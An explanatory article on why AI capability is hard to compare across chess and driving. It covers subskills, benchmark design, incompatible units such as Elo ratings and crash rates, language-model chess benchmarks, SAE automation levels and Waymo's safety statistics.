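# Can AI Capability Be Compared Across Tasks When Chess and Driving Each Contain Many Skills?

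## What is being compared when an AI is said to be good at a task?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds machines to do things that people need intelligence to do, such as playing chess, translating a letter or driving a car. AI evaluation measures how well the machines do them. The public mostly hears its results as short verdicts, such as that a program is "superhuman at chess" or that a driverless car is or is not "as good as a human driver". People then compare these verdicts and conclude that AI has got further with one activity than with the other.

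That conclusion wrongly treats chess and driving as single skills on one scale. Each draws on many skills, and a machine can be far better than people at some and far worse at others. Researchers also score the two activities in unrelated units.

### Tasks, subskills and capabilities

A task is a specified activity with a way of telling success from failure. Winning a game of chess under tournament rules is a task, and so is driving a passenger from a house to an airport without a crash or a traffic offence. A subskill is an ability that the task requires and that someone could test separately. For example, a chess player needs to notice that a capture now will lose a rook three moves later, and a driver needs to judge whether a pedestrian at the kerb is about to step out. Someone can be good at one subskill and poor at the others.

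Researchers often test AI systems with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. In a chess benchmark, the items might be 1,000 positions, each with a known best move, and the score would be the share of positions in which a program finds that move. In a driving benchmark, the items might be 1,000 simulated street scenes, with a pass for each scene that ends without a collision. Volz and Naujoks (2020), in *Towards Game-Playing AI Benchmarks via Performance Reporting Standards*, distinguish benchmarks from "milestone" challenges, in which a system faces one specific problem under fixed conditions, such as the 1997 match in which IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. They admire such wins but think researchers can learn little from them about where a method is strong or weak.

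A capability is a lasting property of a system that explains its success on many tasks, but nobody observes it directly. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) illustrates the difficulty with an imaginary Deep Blue that defeats a world champion and then loses to an amateur. It isn't obvious whether this machine is "good at chess." Calling it that assumes that something stable lies behind its results, and that opponents who are easy for people to beat are also easy for the machine.

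The systems also differ in kind. A chess engine, such as Stockfish, can only take in a chess position and output a move. A general-purpose model, such as a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text), will attempt almost any task a user can describe in words, including chess. Users can also combine tasks. Burden gives the example of solving an equation through poetry in Latin, and concludes that no tester can check every combination.

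### Three comparisons that people run together

A statement that an AI is good at something can feed into any of these comparisons:

- Two systems on one task. Does Stockfish beat an older engine? Does a driverless taxi crash less often than people do on the same streets?
- One system on two tasks. Is a given model better at chess than at driving?
- A task score as a sign of general capability. If a program beats a grandmaster, will it be good at other things as well?

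The easiest comparison is between two systems on the same task under the same conditions. Burden grants that a system that scores 80% on a test is probably better than one that scores 50%. But both may still be poor if the items were trivially easy, and two systems that score 99% may differ a lot if the test has no items hard enough to separate them.

Inferring general capability from a task score requires assuming that whatever produced the score also works on other tasks. *AI Evaluation* (Hernández-Orallo, 2016) describes a simple way this assumption can fail, called the "big switch". A robot could look at a table, recognise either a chess board or a bridge game, and start the matching program. It would score well at both games, though the two programs would have almost nothing in common. In 2003, Sanghi and Dowe applied the same trick to intelligence tests. Their program, less than 1,000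 lines long, averaged about 96 over twelve IQ tests, close to the human average. They had written it for kinds of question they had already seen, and they insisted that it was not intelligent.

Comparing one system on two tasks runs into trouble sooner, over the units.

### Elo points, percentages and crashes

Chess players measure strength with the Elo rating. After a game, the chess federation subtracts the result that the two players' ratings predicted from the player's actual result (1 for a win, ½ for a draw, 0 for a loss), multiplies the difference by a fixed factor, and adds it to the player's rating. The prediction depends only on the gap between the two ratings, so adding 500 points to every player's rating would leave every prediction the same. A rating therefore has meaning only within a pool of players whom games connect, directly or through shared opponents.

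FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, describes its rating scale as "an arbitrary one". By its table, a player rated 200 points above an opponent is expected to score 76% of the available game points. If the lower-rated player wins and has a K-factor of 20, as most established adults rated below 2400 do, that player gains 20 × (1 − 0.24), or about 15 rating points.

Computer chess shows why Elo ratings from different pools of players can't be compared directly. Engines have Elo ratings too, but ChessBase's *Fritz 21 Handbook*, the manual of a commercial chess program, says these are based only on games between computers. An engine's 3600 and a grandmaster's 2800 are therefore not on the same scale. The engine would undoubtedly win, but the size of the gap is uncertain. Ratings can also differ between engine lists. In *Real engine ELO*, a discussion on a computer-chess forum, De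 Billoëz (2026) noticed that Stockfish 17.1 had almost 3800 points on a list of blitz games and 3600 on a list of slower ones, and inferred that at least one figure was wrong. John Kominek, another member, replied that neither was, because the lists are two unconnected pools and each ranks its own members correctly.

Kominek had also seen that ratings can be misleading when the pool of players is badly connected. In a 2023 experiment, he let versions of Stockfish play one another at low computing budgets, but at high budgets each version played only itself. Stockfish 10 came out with a higher rating than Stockfish 11. When he later had the two play 648 games at the same high budget, version 11 won 123 and lost 50, with the rest drawn. De Billoëz's thread describes an older case from 2000, when the keepers of a Swedish rating list thought the top computer ratings looked too high next to those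 of human players. They lowered the computers' ratings by 100 points, although the engines played no worse than before.

A percentage-correct score must fall between 0 and 100, and it depends on which items the testers chose. Hernández-Orallo writes the usual score as a weighted average, the sum of the expected result on each item multiplied by that item's weight in the test. A system that solves 95% of easy items and 35% of hard ones would score 83% on a test with four easy items for every hard one, but 47% if the proportions were reversed.

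Crash rates have a natural zero and no ceiling, and lower is better. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, reports 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, over 271.3 million miles through June 2026. It estimates a rate of 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, after correcting for unreported crashes. The choice of roads affects these rates as the choice of items affects a test score. The human rate is 1.95 in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo's cars have slightly more injury crashes per mile in San Francisco than in Phoenix, but their rate is 90% below the human rate in San Francisco and only 71% below it in Phoenix.

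The comparison also depends on which crashes one counts. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covered about 50 million driverless miles and found 81% fewer injury crashes than among human drivers, close to Waymo's own figure of 82%. The reduction for police-reportable crashes of every severity was 68%, and only 35% in San Francisco.

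A player who gains 100 Elo points can expect to score 64% of the points against a former equal, but nothing in chess or driving determines how many such gains are worth one fewer injury crash per million miles. Hernández-Orallo makes the same point about averaging. If results on one problem run from 0 to 1 and on another from 0 to 10,000, the larger numbers dominate the average, which is harmless only if both are in the same unit, such as euros. Pricing chess wins and avoided injuries would give them a common unit, but the comparison would then measure what people pay for each. Rescaling both scores to run from 0 to 1 stops the larger numbers from dominating, but someone still has to decide which rating and which crash rate count as 1. Human performance is the popular choice, though it has its own difficulties.

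### What "narrow" means

People often say that machines mastered chess first because chess is "narrow". The word can mean that a task involves few kinds of input and few rules, that it calls on few subskills, or that skill at it is of little use elsewhere. A task can be narrow in one of these senses without being narrow in the others.

Chess has 64 squares, six kinds of piece and rules that fit on a few pages. Both players see the whole board, and every game ends in a win, a loss or a draw. Chess is therefore narrow in its inputs and rules, but it may still require many subskills. A player who calculates well may misjudge a quiet position or spoil a won endgame. Volz and Naujoks observe that abilities do not map clearly onto a given game, because a game usually requires several in combination.

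Driving takes place in an open environment, where nobody can list in advance everything that may turn up on a road, and other road users act at the same time rather than taking turns. It sounds like a single thing because it is one occupation, with a licence and a job title.

Usefulness for other tasks is harder to judge, partly because it can refer to the finished system or to the methods behind it. Hernández-Orallo notes that a rover on Mars and a driverless car on Earth can share navigation techniques, although each finished product is extremely specialised. *A Framework for Searching for General Artificial Intelligence* (Rosa and Feyereisl, 2016) applies "narrow" to the machine, not the task, and describes narrow AI as usually solving only one specific problem and being unable to transfer skills between domains. A chess engine is narrow in that sense, but people and general-purpose models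 also play chess, so the engine's narrowness is not evidence that the game itself is narrow.

### What counts as one task, or one skill

People who maintain chess engine rating lists rate blitz and slower games separately, in effect treating them as two tasks, while a newspaper that calls a program superhuman at chess treats them as one. Driving can also be divided. Waymo's comparison covers ordinary streets in five metropolitan areas but excludes freeways, so "driving" there means much less than a licence permits. Neither the broad nor the narrow usage is a mistake, because tasks have no natural boundaries and people draw them to suit a purpose.

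Burden, following earlier work by Hernández-Orallo, formally defines a task as a set of instances that vary along certain parameters. For finding a path through a maze, these might be the maze's width and height, the layout of its walls and the position of the goal. The definition makes explicit that whoever picks the parameters also decides what the task includes. Someone who adds mazes with moving walls can call the result a harder version of the old task or a new one.

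Skills are, if anything, harder to define than tasks. Rosa and Feyereisl treat "ability", "heuristic", "behavior", "strategy" and "trick" as synonyms for "skill", and their examples range from detecting an edge in a picture to understanding language. By that usage, driving might involve one skill or several thousand. The claim that a machine beats people at nine tenths of the skills involved therefore has no fixed meaning until the speaker explains how they divided the skills, because splitting one strong skill into ten raises the share without changing the machine.

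This does not make every division equally good. Capabilities are constructs, meaning properties that researchers postulate to explain what they observe, and Burden points out that gravity is a construct too. Constructs need validation, and for AI he puts most weight on prediction. By that standard, a division of driving into skills is good only to the extent that scores on those skills predict how well someone will drive on roads where they haven't been tested.

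### Scoring tasks and scoring abilities

Hernández-Orallo distinguishes two broad kinds of AI evaluation, task-oriented and ability-oriented. In task-oriented evaluation, researchers fix a task and measure how well a system performs it. In ability-oriented evaluation, they characterise the system by its cognitive abilities, which he defines as properties that allow an individual to perform well in a range of information-processing tasks. Researchers infer these abilities from performance on tasks. Spatial ability, for instance, is necessary but not sufficient for driving a car.

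He recommends task-oriented evaluation for specialised systems and ability-oriented evaluation for general ones. That seems right, because someone buying a chess engine only needs to know how well it plays chess, while someone buying a general-purpose model will give it jobs that no tester has thought of. When he wrote, there had been few general systems and task scores had seemed sufficient, but they no longer do.

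Burden, who uses the terms "performance" and "capability" instead, shows the practical difference with mazes. A performance-oriented report gives the percentage of test mazes that a system solved. A capability-oriented report might give the size of the largest maze it solves reliably. Adding a hundred small mazes to the test raises the percentage but doesn't change the largest size.

Chess and driving have no common unit of performance, but both may require planning. If researchers could measure a system's planning ability, that measurement would be relevant to both tasks. To do this, they need to know what each test item demands and how that demand affects the result, which is difficult because most items demand several abilities at once. They also need construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the capability its designers claim it measures. A test can have construct validity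 for one population but not for another. A dog, for example, would score zero on a written intelligence test partly because it cannot read.

A test can have an ability in its name without being ability-oriented. Entrants in the planning competition, a regular contest for AI programs, solve planning problems, but Hernández-Orallo notes that they cannot determine when a problem calls for planning. Researchers make that decision when they build a planning module into a larger system.

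*Just aware enough* (Meertens, Lee and Deroy, 2026) argues that an evaluation of AI awareness should predict how a system performs in its own domain and also generalise to abilities, so that testers can compare systems as different as a swarm of firefighting drones and a neural network that reads medical images. The paper defines awareness as a system's abilities to process, store and use information in pursuit of a goal, and it proposes reporting the result as a profile over several dimensions. It adds that the tester has to choose what to count as one system, since tests of single drones reveal little about what the swarm can do.

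## Which skills does chess require, and how unevenly do machines have them?

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that chess masters looked about as far ahead as weaker players and considered about as many moves, perhaps fewer. But the masters considered better moves, while weaker players spent a lot of time working out the consequences of bad ones.

De Groot did find a large difference in memory. He showed players a position from an unfamiliar master game for a few seconds and asked them to rebuild it. Grandmasters and masters placed about 93% of the pieces on the right squares, and players one class below them placed about 72%.

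### What strong players can do

In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) repeated the experiment and added boards with randomly placed pieces. They tested three people: a master, a good amateur and a beginner. Each looked at a position for five seconds, then rebuilt it from memory on an empty board. In middlegame positions from real games, with 24 to 26 pieces, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly at the first attempt, the amateur eight and the beginner four. In endgames, with 12 to 15 pieces, the scores were closer, at eight, seven and four.

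The master's advantage disappeared on the random boards, and all three people did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. So the master's memory wasn't better in general. Chase and Simon proposed that players store familiar groups of pieces as single units, called chunks. If short-term memory holds about five chunks, a master who recalls 20 pieces must be storing four or five pieces in each.

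To find where one chunk ended and the next began, Chase and Simon filmed the players copying a position that stayed in view. Players rarely took more than two seconds between pieces they placed after the same glance, so the researchers treated longer pauses as boundaries.

The original experiment tested only one master. *Expert Chess Memory*, a later repeat of the experiment, confirmed the two-second boundary but found that its masters used substantially larger chunks. Other experiments have found that strong players keep some advantage on random boards. The size of the effect on real positions is not in doubt, though, and it suggests that much of what looks like foresight is recognition.

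Recognition is one of at least five skills that a strong player needs:

- Recognising patterns, such as a knight move that attacks the king and queen at once.
- Calculating, which means working out a specific sequence of moves and replies without touching the pieces.
- Judging positions, or deciding who stands better when no forced sequence settles the matter.
- Knowing openings and endgames that other people have already worked out.
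- Managing the clock, so as to spend the time on the moves that need it.

### How engines trade judgement for search

A chess engine does most of its work with two of these, calculation and judgement, which programmers call search and evaluation. The classic method goes like this:

1. The engine lists every legal move in the current position, typically about 35.
2. It lists every reply to each move, every answer to each reply, and so on to some depth.
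3. It gives each final position a number, usually in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. A score of +100 means that White's advantage is worth one extra pawn.
4. It works backwards, assuming that White always picks the highest available number and Black the lowest.

Suppose White can play move A or move B. After B, Black's two replies lead to +50 and +20, so B is worth +20. After A, the first reply the engine examines leads to −100. The engine can stop examining A, because Black already has a reply that makes A worse than B. This shortcut is called alpha-beta pruning. Six half-moves ahead there are about 35⁶, or 1.8 billion, final positions. If the engine examines the best moves first, pruning cuts that to about 86,000, so the engine can search roughly twice as deep in the same time.

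Deeper search can make up for poor judgement. An engine that evaluates positions only by counting pieces will count a doomed rook at full value. If the engine searches far enough ahead to reach the capture, the rook is gone from the final position and the count is right. An engine that could search every line to the end of the game would need no judgement at all. This is an example of compensation, where strength in one subskill makes up for weakness in another.

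Chess engines differ in how much they rely on search and how much on judging positions well. Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997, could examine up to 200 million positions a second, using a hand-made evaluation that recognised about 8,000 patterns. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, used a neural network trained through self-play to evaluate positions and suggest which moves to examine. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, it won 155 games and lost six while examining about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's roughly 60 million. AlphaZero's selective search was closer to the approach of de Groot's masters, who considered a small number of good moves.

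In 2020 Stockfish's developers adopted part of the same idea by adding a small neural network, which runs fast because each move changes only a few of its inputs. In 2023 they removed the hand-written evaluation altogether, so the current program combines very fast search with learned evaluation.

Chess engines can get endgame knowledge from tables. Programmers have worked out every position with seven or fewer pieces and stored the results, and an engine with access to these tables plays such endings perfectly.

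Engines long had a well-known weakness in judging fortresses, positions where the weaker side can hold a draw because the stronger side has no way to break through. For example, pawns may lock the board from one edge to the other, with White a rook ahead but Black guarding every square where the rook could enter. A good player quickly sees that neither side can make progress. An engine that values a rook at five pawns scores the position +500 for White, and gives the same score after ten or thirty moves of shuffling. Search can't correct this, because every line it examines ends in a position that scores just as well. The game is drawn only under the fifty-move rule, once each side has made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, and that is usually far beyond the engine's horizon.

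Modern engines judge fortresses better than older ones did. Endgame tablebases give the exact result for the simplest fortresses, neural networks recognise some of the others, and Stockfish lowers its evaluation as the fifty-move count rises. Stockfish can still report a winning advantage in a drawn, locked position with many pieces, but few games reach such a position, so these errors barely lower its rating. An engine's Elo rating is therefore almost no evidence of how well it judges fortresses.

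### Where language models are strong and weak

A chess engine keeps an exact record of the board and uses the rules to generate only legal moves. A large language model usually receives the position as a line of text in a standard notation called FEN and has to work out where each piece stands, which is an additional subskill that human players rarely think about.

Wen, Tang and Anderson (2025), in *ChessQA*, tested this subskill and several others separately. Their 3,500 questions fall into five categories, roughly in the order in which people learn the game:

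- Structural (1,100 questions) covers the rules and the state of the board, such as listing all legal moves or giving the position after a series of moves.
- Motifs (600) asks for recurring tactical patterns, such as a piece that cannot move because it shields its king.
- Short Tactics (900) asks for the first move of a puzzle.
- Position Judgment (500) asks which of five values, from −400 to +400 centipawns, matches Stockfish's evaluation.
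- Semantic (400) offers four human comments, of which one is true and informative about the position.

GPT-5 with reasoning switched on did best of the 15 models tested on ChessQA, answering 79.3% of questions correctly. It scored 97% on Structural questions but only 40% on Position Judgment, where guessing would give 20%. Short Tactics was the hardest category for the models overall, with a mean score of 17.4%. GPT-5's overall score is high partly because ChessQA has more than twice as many questions on rules as on judgement.

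Even these category scores mix subskills. Wen and colleagues found that some of GPT-5's wrong answers included misplaced or nonexistent pieces, while others contained sound analysis but ended in the wrong move. Adding a plain list of the pieces to the question raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's overall score from 24.1% to 31.0% and Claude 3.5 Haiku's from 14.5% to 23.5%. Some apparent weakness in tactics or judgement therefore comes from trouble reading the board.

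In *ChessArena*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) found an even wider spread within single models. They compared language models with Maia-1100, an engine built to play like a human amateur, and with a program that picks legal moves at random. The table's second column of figures shows the share of positions in which the player chose one of Stockfish's top three moves. For this test, the language models were given a list of legal moves. A puzzle counts as solved only if every move is right.

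| Player | Names the piece on a square | Picks a top-three move | Solves the puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 98.5% | 58.7% | 55.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 37.6% | 14.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.0% | 25.9% | 7.2% |
| Maia-1100 | – | 78.3% | 74.6% |
| Random mover | – | 14.8% | 0.7% |

The three language models all score nearly perfectly in the first column, but o3 solves four times as many puzzles as Gemini 2.5 Pro, a difference that testing only the first column would miss.

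Liu and colleagues also made models play "blindfold", giving them only the list of past moves. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking could list a piece's legal moves almost perfectly when shown the position. When it had to choose a move without a list of legal ones, its choice was legal 90.7% of the time with the board shown and 43.6% of the time blindfold. o3's rate fell much less, from 98.0% to 86.9%. Knowing the rules and keeping track of the board are evidently separate subskills, and models differ more on the second.

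### Familiar and unfamiliar positions

A model that plays well may be repeating good moves from its training text. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, tried to separate memory from reasoning by building three sets of 500 positions. The first set contains opening positions that occur at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. They made the second by playing ten random moves for each side from the starting position and discarding any position in the database. They made the third by placing kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares.

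They scored each move by its centipawn loss, which is how much it worsened the player's position according to Stockfish. An illegal move counted as a loss of 1,000, the maximum. At its lowest reasoning setting, Gemini 3 Flash lost an average of 14 centipawns in familiar positions, 207 in the second set and 729 on random boards. Its share of illegal moves rose from 0.2% to 8.2% to 51.6%. With extended reasoning off, Claude Opus 4.6's share rose from 2.2% to 17.0% to 72.0%.

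However, random boards may simply be harder. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine based on AlphaZero's design, also did better on some of the three sets than others, with average losses between 4 and 54 centipawns. Pleiss and colleagues therefore put more weight on the illegal moves, since the rules are the same in every position. That seems right, but Claude's figure needs correcting because its answer ran into the length limit in 200 of the 500 random positions. Without those, 54.3% of its moves are still illegal.

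Reasoning narrows the gap between familiar and random positions in absolute terms. With moderate reasoning effort, GPT-5's average loss fell by 77% in familiar positions and by 65% on random boards, to 12 and 299 centipawns. The latter is roughly equivalent to losing a knight or bishop on every move. The experiment had no human players, so it can't show how much worse people would do on the same boards. Chase and Simon's master lost his memory advantage when the pieces were placed at random, but he would presumably still have known how they move.

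### Puzzles and whole games

Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) tests one decision at a time. The research group generated 100 new positions by having Stockfish play at various strengths, then kept those in which full-strength Stockfish found a single best move that the weaker player had missed, except where that move was an obvious capture. A model gets the position as text, can use up to a million tokens (word fragments), and scores a point only if it gives the exact move.

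Five people each tried 20 of these puzzles. The two best, with US ratings of 2400 and 2035, both solved 75%. Players rated 2265 and 1700 solved 50% and 47%, and one with an online rating of 2000 solved 40%. Scores did not consistently rise with rating, but chance could explain much of this because each person tried only 20 puzzles. The sampled puzzles were also slightly harder than the full set, and AI models scored 5.4 percentage points lower on them on average.

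When Epoch AI published the benchmark in December 2025, no leading model reached 40%. By July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 64%, the highest of 55 models, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). That score is within reach of Epoch AI's best human solvers.

The July score comes from version 1 of the test, which Epoch AI replaced in October. An outside audit had found that several Claude configurations often used up their token budget without giving an answer. This counted as a failure, so their scores partly reflected whether they finished within the budget. Version 2 prompts a model to continue if it stops early and asks for an immediate answer if the budget runs out. Epoch AI describes scores on the two versions as broadly similar but not exactly comparable, and no longer shows the old ones.

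Whole games produce a different order. One public leaderboard has language models play each other and a few engines whose ratings it fixes in advance, so that its scale roughly matches that of the online chess site Lichess. Its ratings in November 2026 included these:

| Player (reasoning setting) | Rating | 95% interval | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | 2243 | 2038–2449 | 13 |
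| GPT-6 Astra (high) | 1996 | 1895–2096 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (high) | 1867 | 1637–2098 | 11 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | 1643 | 1545–1741 | 118 |
| Maia-1100 | 1628 | fixed | 537 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (high) | 1587 | 1416–1758 | 23 |

In *ChessArena*, no language model could beat Maia-1100. Twenty model configurations now rank above it on the leaderboard, though some have played only a few games. Gemini 4 Carbon's rating corresponds to roughly 2130 on the FIDE scale, which is very strong for an amateur. The leaderboard sets no time limit per move, so these ratings don't measure how well models manage the clock.

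GPT-5.6 Sol, the July leader on puzzles, is rated 56 points below gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a model from 2023, in games. The standard error of that difference is about 100 points, so the games don't show which is stronger. More reasoning didn't help GPT-5.6 Sol, which is rated 1495 after 17 games at its "xhigh" setting.

The puzzle champion plays no better than a model three years older, partly because the older model is unusually good at chess for its time. It continues text, and the internet contains many written records of games. Liu and colleagues cite Nicholas Carlini's discovery that it could play when given a game in that form, and add that deeper analysis pointed to memorised patterns. The older model's first attempt at a move is legal 99.6% of the time, against 98.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If errors are independent, this small difference compounds, so the older model gets through 40 moves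 without an illegal attempt in about 85% of games and GPT-5.6 Sol in about 59%. The leaderboard allows one retry, and a second illegal move loses the game.

The puzzles also leave out much of what a game requires. Epoch AI selected positions with one clearly best move, but many positions in a game offer several reasonable ones. Choosing between them takes the kind of judgement on which GPT-5 scored 40% in *ChessQA*. A player also has to keep avoiding blunders after finding a brilliant move. Nobody has measured how much each of these factors contributes to GPT-5.6 Sol's gap, but together they make it much less surprising.

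### Why leaderboards disagree

Other leaderboards give similar models very different ratings. *ChessArena* rates Maia-1100 at 2220 and the random mover at 1524, while the full-game leaderboard rates them at 1628 and 400. Subtracting a constant would not reconcile the two scales, because Maia-1100 is 592 points higher on *ChessArena* and the random mover is 1,124 points higher.

The choice of opponents explains some of this. In *ChessArena*, every player started at 1500 and gained or lost points by playing others in the pool. The random mover gained points from language models that forfeited because they couldn't produce a legal move. The other leaderboard assigns its random mover 400, the lowest rating Lichess gives.

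Results also depend on how a test handles illegal moves. In *ChessArena*, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1819 with a list of legal moves and 1616 without one, although the margins of error overlap. Kaggle Game Arena, a Google-owned platform, was more lenient in its first chess tournament, in August 2025, and gave models three retries after an illegal move before they forfeited. A model that often finds a legal move on the second or third attempt would lose far fewer games under Kaggle's rule than under a stricter one.

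The form of the prompt can also change a rating. GPT-4.1 was rated 1686 in *ChessArena* when it could write out some reasoning and 1583 when it had to answer with only a move. The Aggregate Digest lists another leaderboard that separates such conditions into "Reasoning" and "Continuation" tables, each with a different leader.

These choices can reverse the order of models as well as shift their ratings. Doroshenko (2026) reported in *AI Benchmark Digest* that GPT-5.5 led LLM Chess, a leaderboard by the developer Maxim Saplin, in May 2026 with a rating of 1532, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 1511. On the full-game leaderboard, at the same medium reasoning setting, Gemini 3.1 Pro has 2037 after 60 games and GPT-5.5 has 464 after 41. Saplin's setup lets a model request a list of legal moves before it chooses, while on the full-game leaderboard it has to work them out. This difference probably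 accounts for part of the reversal, since 2.4% of GPT-5.5's first attempts on the full-game leaderboard are illegal, compared with 0.5% of Gemini's. Measuring how much it accounts for would require running both models against the same opponents, with and without the list.

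## Which skills does driving require, and how unevenly do machines have them?

Suppose a car comes to roadworks on a two-lane street. Cones block its lane, and a worker with a stop sign has traffic from each direction take turns using the other lane. A competent driver notices the cones, understands that the worker's sign overrides the painted line, waits, and then steers past in the oncoming lane.

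Driving through a gap when a worker gives permission takes more than one skill, though most people would call it one manoeuvre. A car could steer through the gap perfectly and still set off before the worker gave permission. Chess researchers can test subskills separately partly because the rules define every legal move. Driving has no complete list of moves, so anyone who wants to test drivers must first decide what the parts of driving are.

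### Dividing driving into parts

The most detailed attempt to list the skills driving requires is *Driver Education Task Analysis* (McKnight and Adams, 1970), which aimed to establish what American driving courses should teach. McKnight and Adams worked for what is now the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety. They decided against simply watching people drive because observers would spend most of their time on a few repetitive actions, might never see the rare critical ones, and couldn't see a driver noticing or deciding anything.

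McKnight and Adams listed about 1,000 features of drivers, cars, roads, traffic and weather that can require a response, such as a curve or a patch of snow. Then they worked through combinations, because a snow-covered hill requires some behaviours that neither a hill nor snow would require alone. A thousand features make almost 500,000 pairs, so they first ruled out whole categories that were unlikely to interact. They seldom combined more than three features, because situations with four were too specific to be useful.

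They ended up with more than 1,500 behaviours, grouped into 45 tasks. Task 32 is passing another vehicle. Just deciding whether to pass involves reading signs and lane markings and judging how much clear road is available and how fast the vehicle ahead is going. Ninety-four driving teachers, police officers and other traffic-safety specialists then ranked the behaviours by how critical they were, on a scale from −20 to +20. Judging the available passing distance scored +16, and looking for roadside signs scored +5.

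Human drivers have uneven skills too, and they judge distance badly. In an experiment that McKnight and Adams cite, drivers consistently underestimated how much road they needed for passing, and the researchers considered over three quarters of their estimates at 50 miles per hour dangerous.

McKnight and Adams sorted behaviours by the situations that call for them. The roadworks would therefore fall under several headings, with the cones under road obstructions, the oncoming cars under traffic, and the steering under basic control. They chose this arrangement to make items easy to look up, and did not think it reflected the inherent structure of driving. They could equally have sorted by type of response, such as controlling speed, or by mental process, such as identifying hazards.

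The Dutch psychologist John Michon instead divided driving into three levels of decision in 1985, which Salvucci (2006) summarises in *Modeling Driver Behavior*. Operational processes involve working the controls and keeping the car stable. Tactical processes govern safe interaction with the surroundings and other vehicles. Strategic processes cover higher-level matters such as planning the route. At the roadworks, deciding whether to take another street is strategic, waiting for the worker's signal and choosing when to move is tactical, and keeping the car between the cones and the far kerb is operational. Salvucci adds that a driver has to interleave these processes continually, so it isn't enough to be able to do each one separately.

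Engineers mostly use a narrower definition from J3016, a standard published by SAE International, an association of vehicle engineers. Its central term is the "dynamic driving task", which covers the operational and tactical work of driving in traffic. The standard explicitly excludes strategic choices such as whether, when and where to travel (SAE International, 2016). Getting past the cones is therefore part of this task, but deciding to avoid them by taking another street is not.

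J3016 also separates driving from the "fallback", in which a person or system takes over the driving or brings the car to a reasonably safe stop after the driving system fails or leaves the conditions it was built for. According to SAE International, a system that can drive can't necessarily perform the fallback. For example, a car might follow a lane flawlessly but have no safe way to respond when mud covers its camera.

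### What the SAE levels describe

J3016 is best known for its six levels of driving automation, from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full). People often read them as grades, as if a Level 4 car must drive better than a Level 2 car. But a level describes how a system and a human divide the work:

- At Level 1, the system either steers or controls the speed, and the human does the rest.
- At Level 2, it does both, but the human has to supervise constantly.
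- At Level 3, it performs the whole dynamic driving task, and the human must be ready to take over when asked.
- At Level 4, it also handles the fallback, so nobody needs to be ready.
- At Level 5, it does all this wherever and whenever a human could reasonably drive.

Levels 1 to 4 apply only within an "operational design domain", the conditions in which the manufacturer designed the system to work. These might include certain streets, a top speed and dry weather. The manufacturer chooses both the domain and the level.

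A driverless shuttle that circles a university campus at 10 miles per hour is a Level 4 system. A car that steers, brakes and changes lanes on almost any road in the country while its owner watches is at Level 2. The shuttle has the higher level, though the car may well have more driving skills. If the manufacturer redesigned the car to need no supervision on one quiet street, it would reach Level 4 there without driving any better elsewhere.

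Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide, points out that the levels describe features rather than whole vehicles, and that these features may not always be switched on or available. One car can have a Level 3 feature for traffic jams and a Level 2 feature for everything else.

Waymo's driverless taxis remained at Level 4 when the company took them off US freeways in November 2026, although their operational design domain shrank.

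### Testing one ability at a time

To find out which skills a machine has, a tester needs situations that isolate them. NHTSA's 2018 framework for this describes a test by the manoeuvre, the operating conditions, the objects and events the car must respond to, and any failure the tester introduces. It draws on lists of "behavioural competencies", such as merging at high speed, responding to temporary traffic signs and obeying a police officer who is directing traffic.

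A test based on the roadworks might require the car to steer around an obstruction on a dry city street at noon, with a set of cones and a worker holding a sign. The tester could replace noon with dusk, or the sign with a hand signal, and keep everything else the same. If the car copes with the sign but not with the hand signal, its difficulty is with the hand signal rather than the cones or the steering.

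Researchers who develop driving software can run many such tests in a simulator. Bench2Drive, a benchmark from 2024, uses 220 short routes, each built around a difficult situation. It groups the routes under five abilities: merging, overtaking, emergency braking, giving way and responding to traffic signs. A system gets a success rate for each ability, as well as overall scores. Short routes make failures easier to interpret, because on a long route a car that crashes in the first minute never reaches the later situations.

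The abilities Bench2Drive tests are still broad. A system might fail at overtaking because it misjudges the gap, like the drivers in the passing experiment, or because it doesn't notice an oncoming car, and the success rate would be the same either way. The other road users in a simulator also do only what their programmers thought of, which matters most for the unusual situations that cause trouble on real roads.

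### Waymo's record on city streets

Real roads provide more varied evidence, though nobody controls the conditions. Waymo reports 841 fewer injury crashes than it would expect from human drivers over the same 271 million miles, an 82% reduction. The data come from Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. Crashes with a serious or fatal injury were 95% less common.

The company did this analysis itself, using methods that it has published in peer-reviewed journals. Waymo arrives at the injury figure in four steps:

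1. It counts every crash in which anyone was hurt, regardless of fault, from the reports that operators of driverless cars must file with NHTSA.
2. It calculates a human crash rate from police reports and mileage estimates for the same areas. It includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways.
3. It raises that rate, because NHTSA estimates that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police.
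4. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most, since busy districts have more crashes per mile.

The third step seems the easiest to dispute because it relies on a national estimate that may not fit these cities. Without it, the human rate would fall from 3.77 injury crashes per million miles to about 2.56, but Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74% lower. Waymo doesn't make this correction for serious injuries, where the difference is even larger.

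Waymo doesn't adjust its comparison of crash rates with ordinary cars for the time of day, because it lacks good data on when people drive. Crash rates are usually higher late at night. If Waymo's taxis do a larger share of their driving at those hours than ordinary cars do, the comparison makes the taxis look worse than it should.

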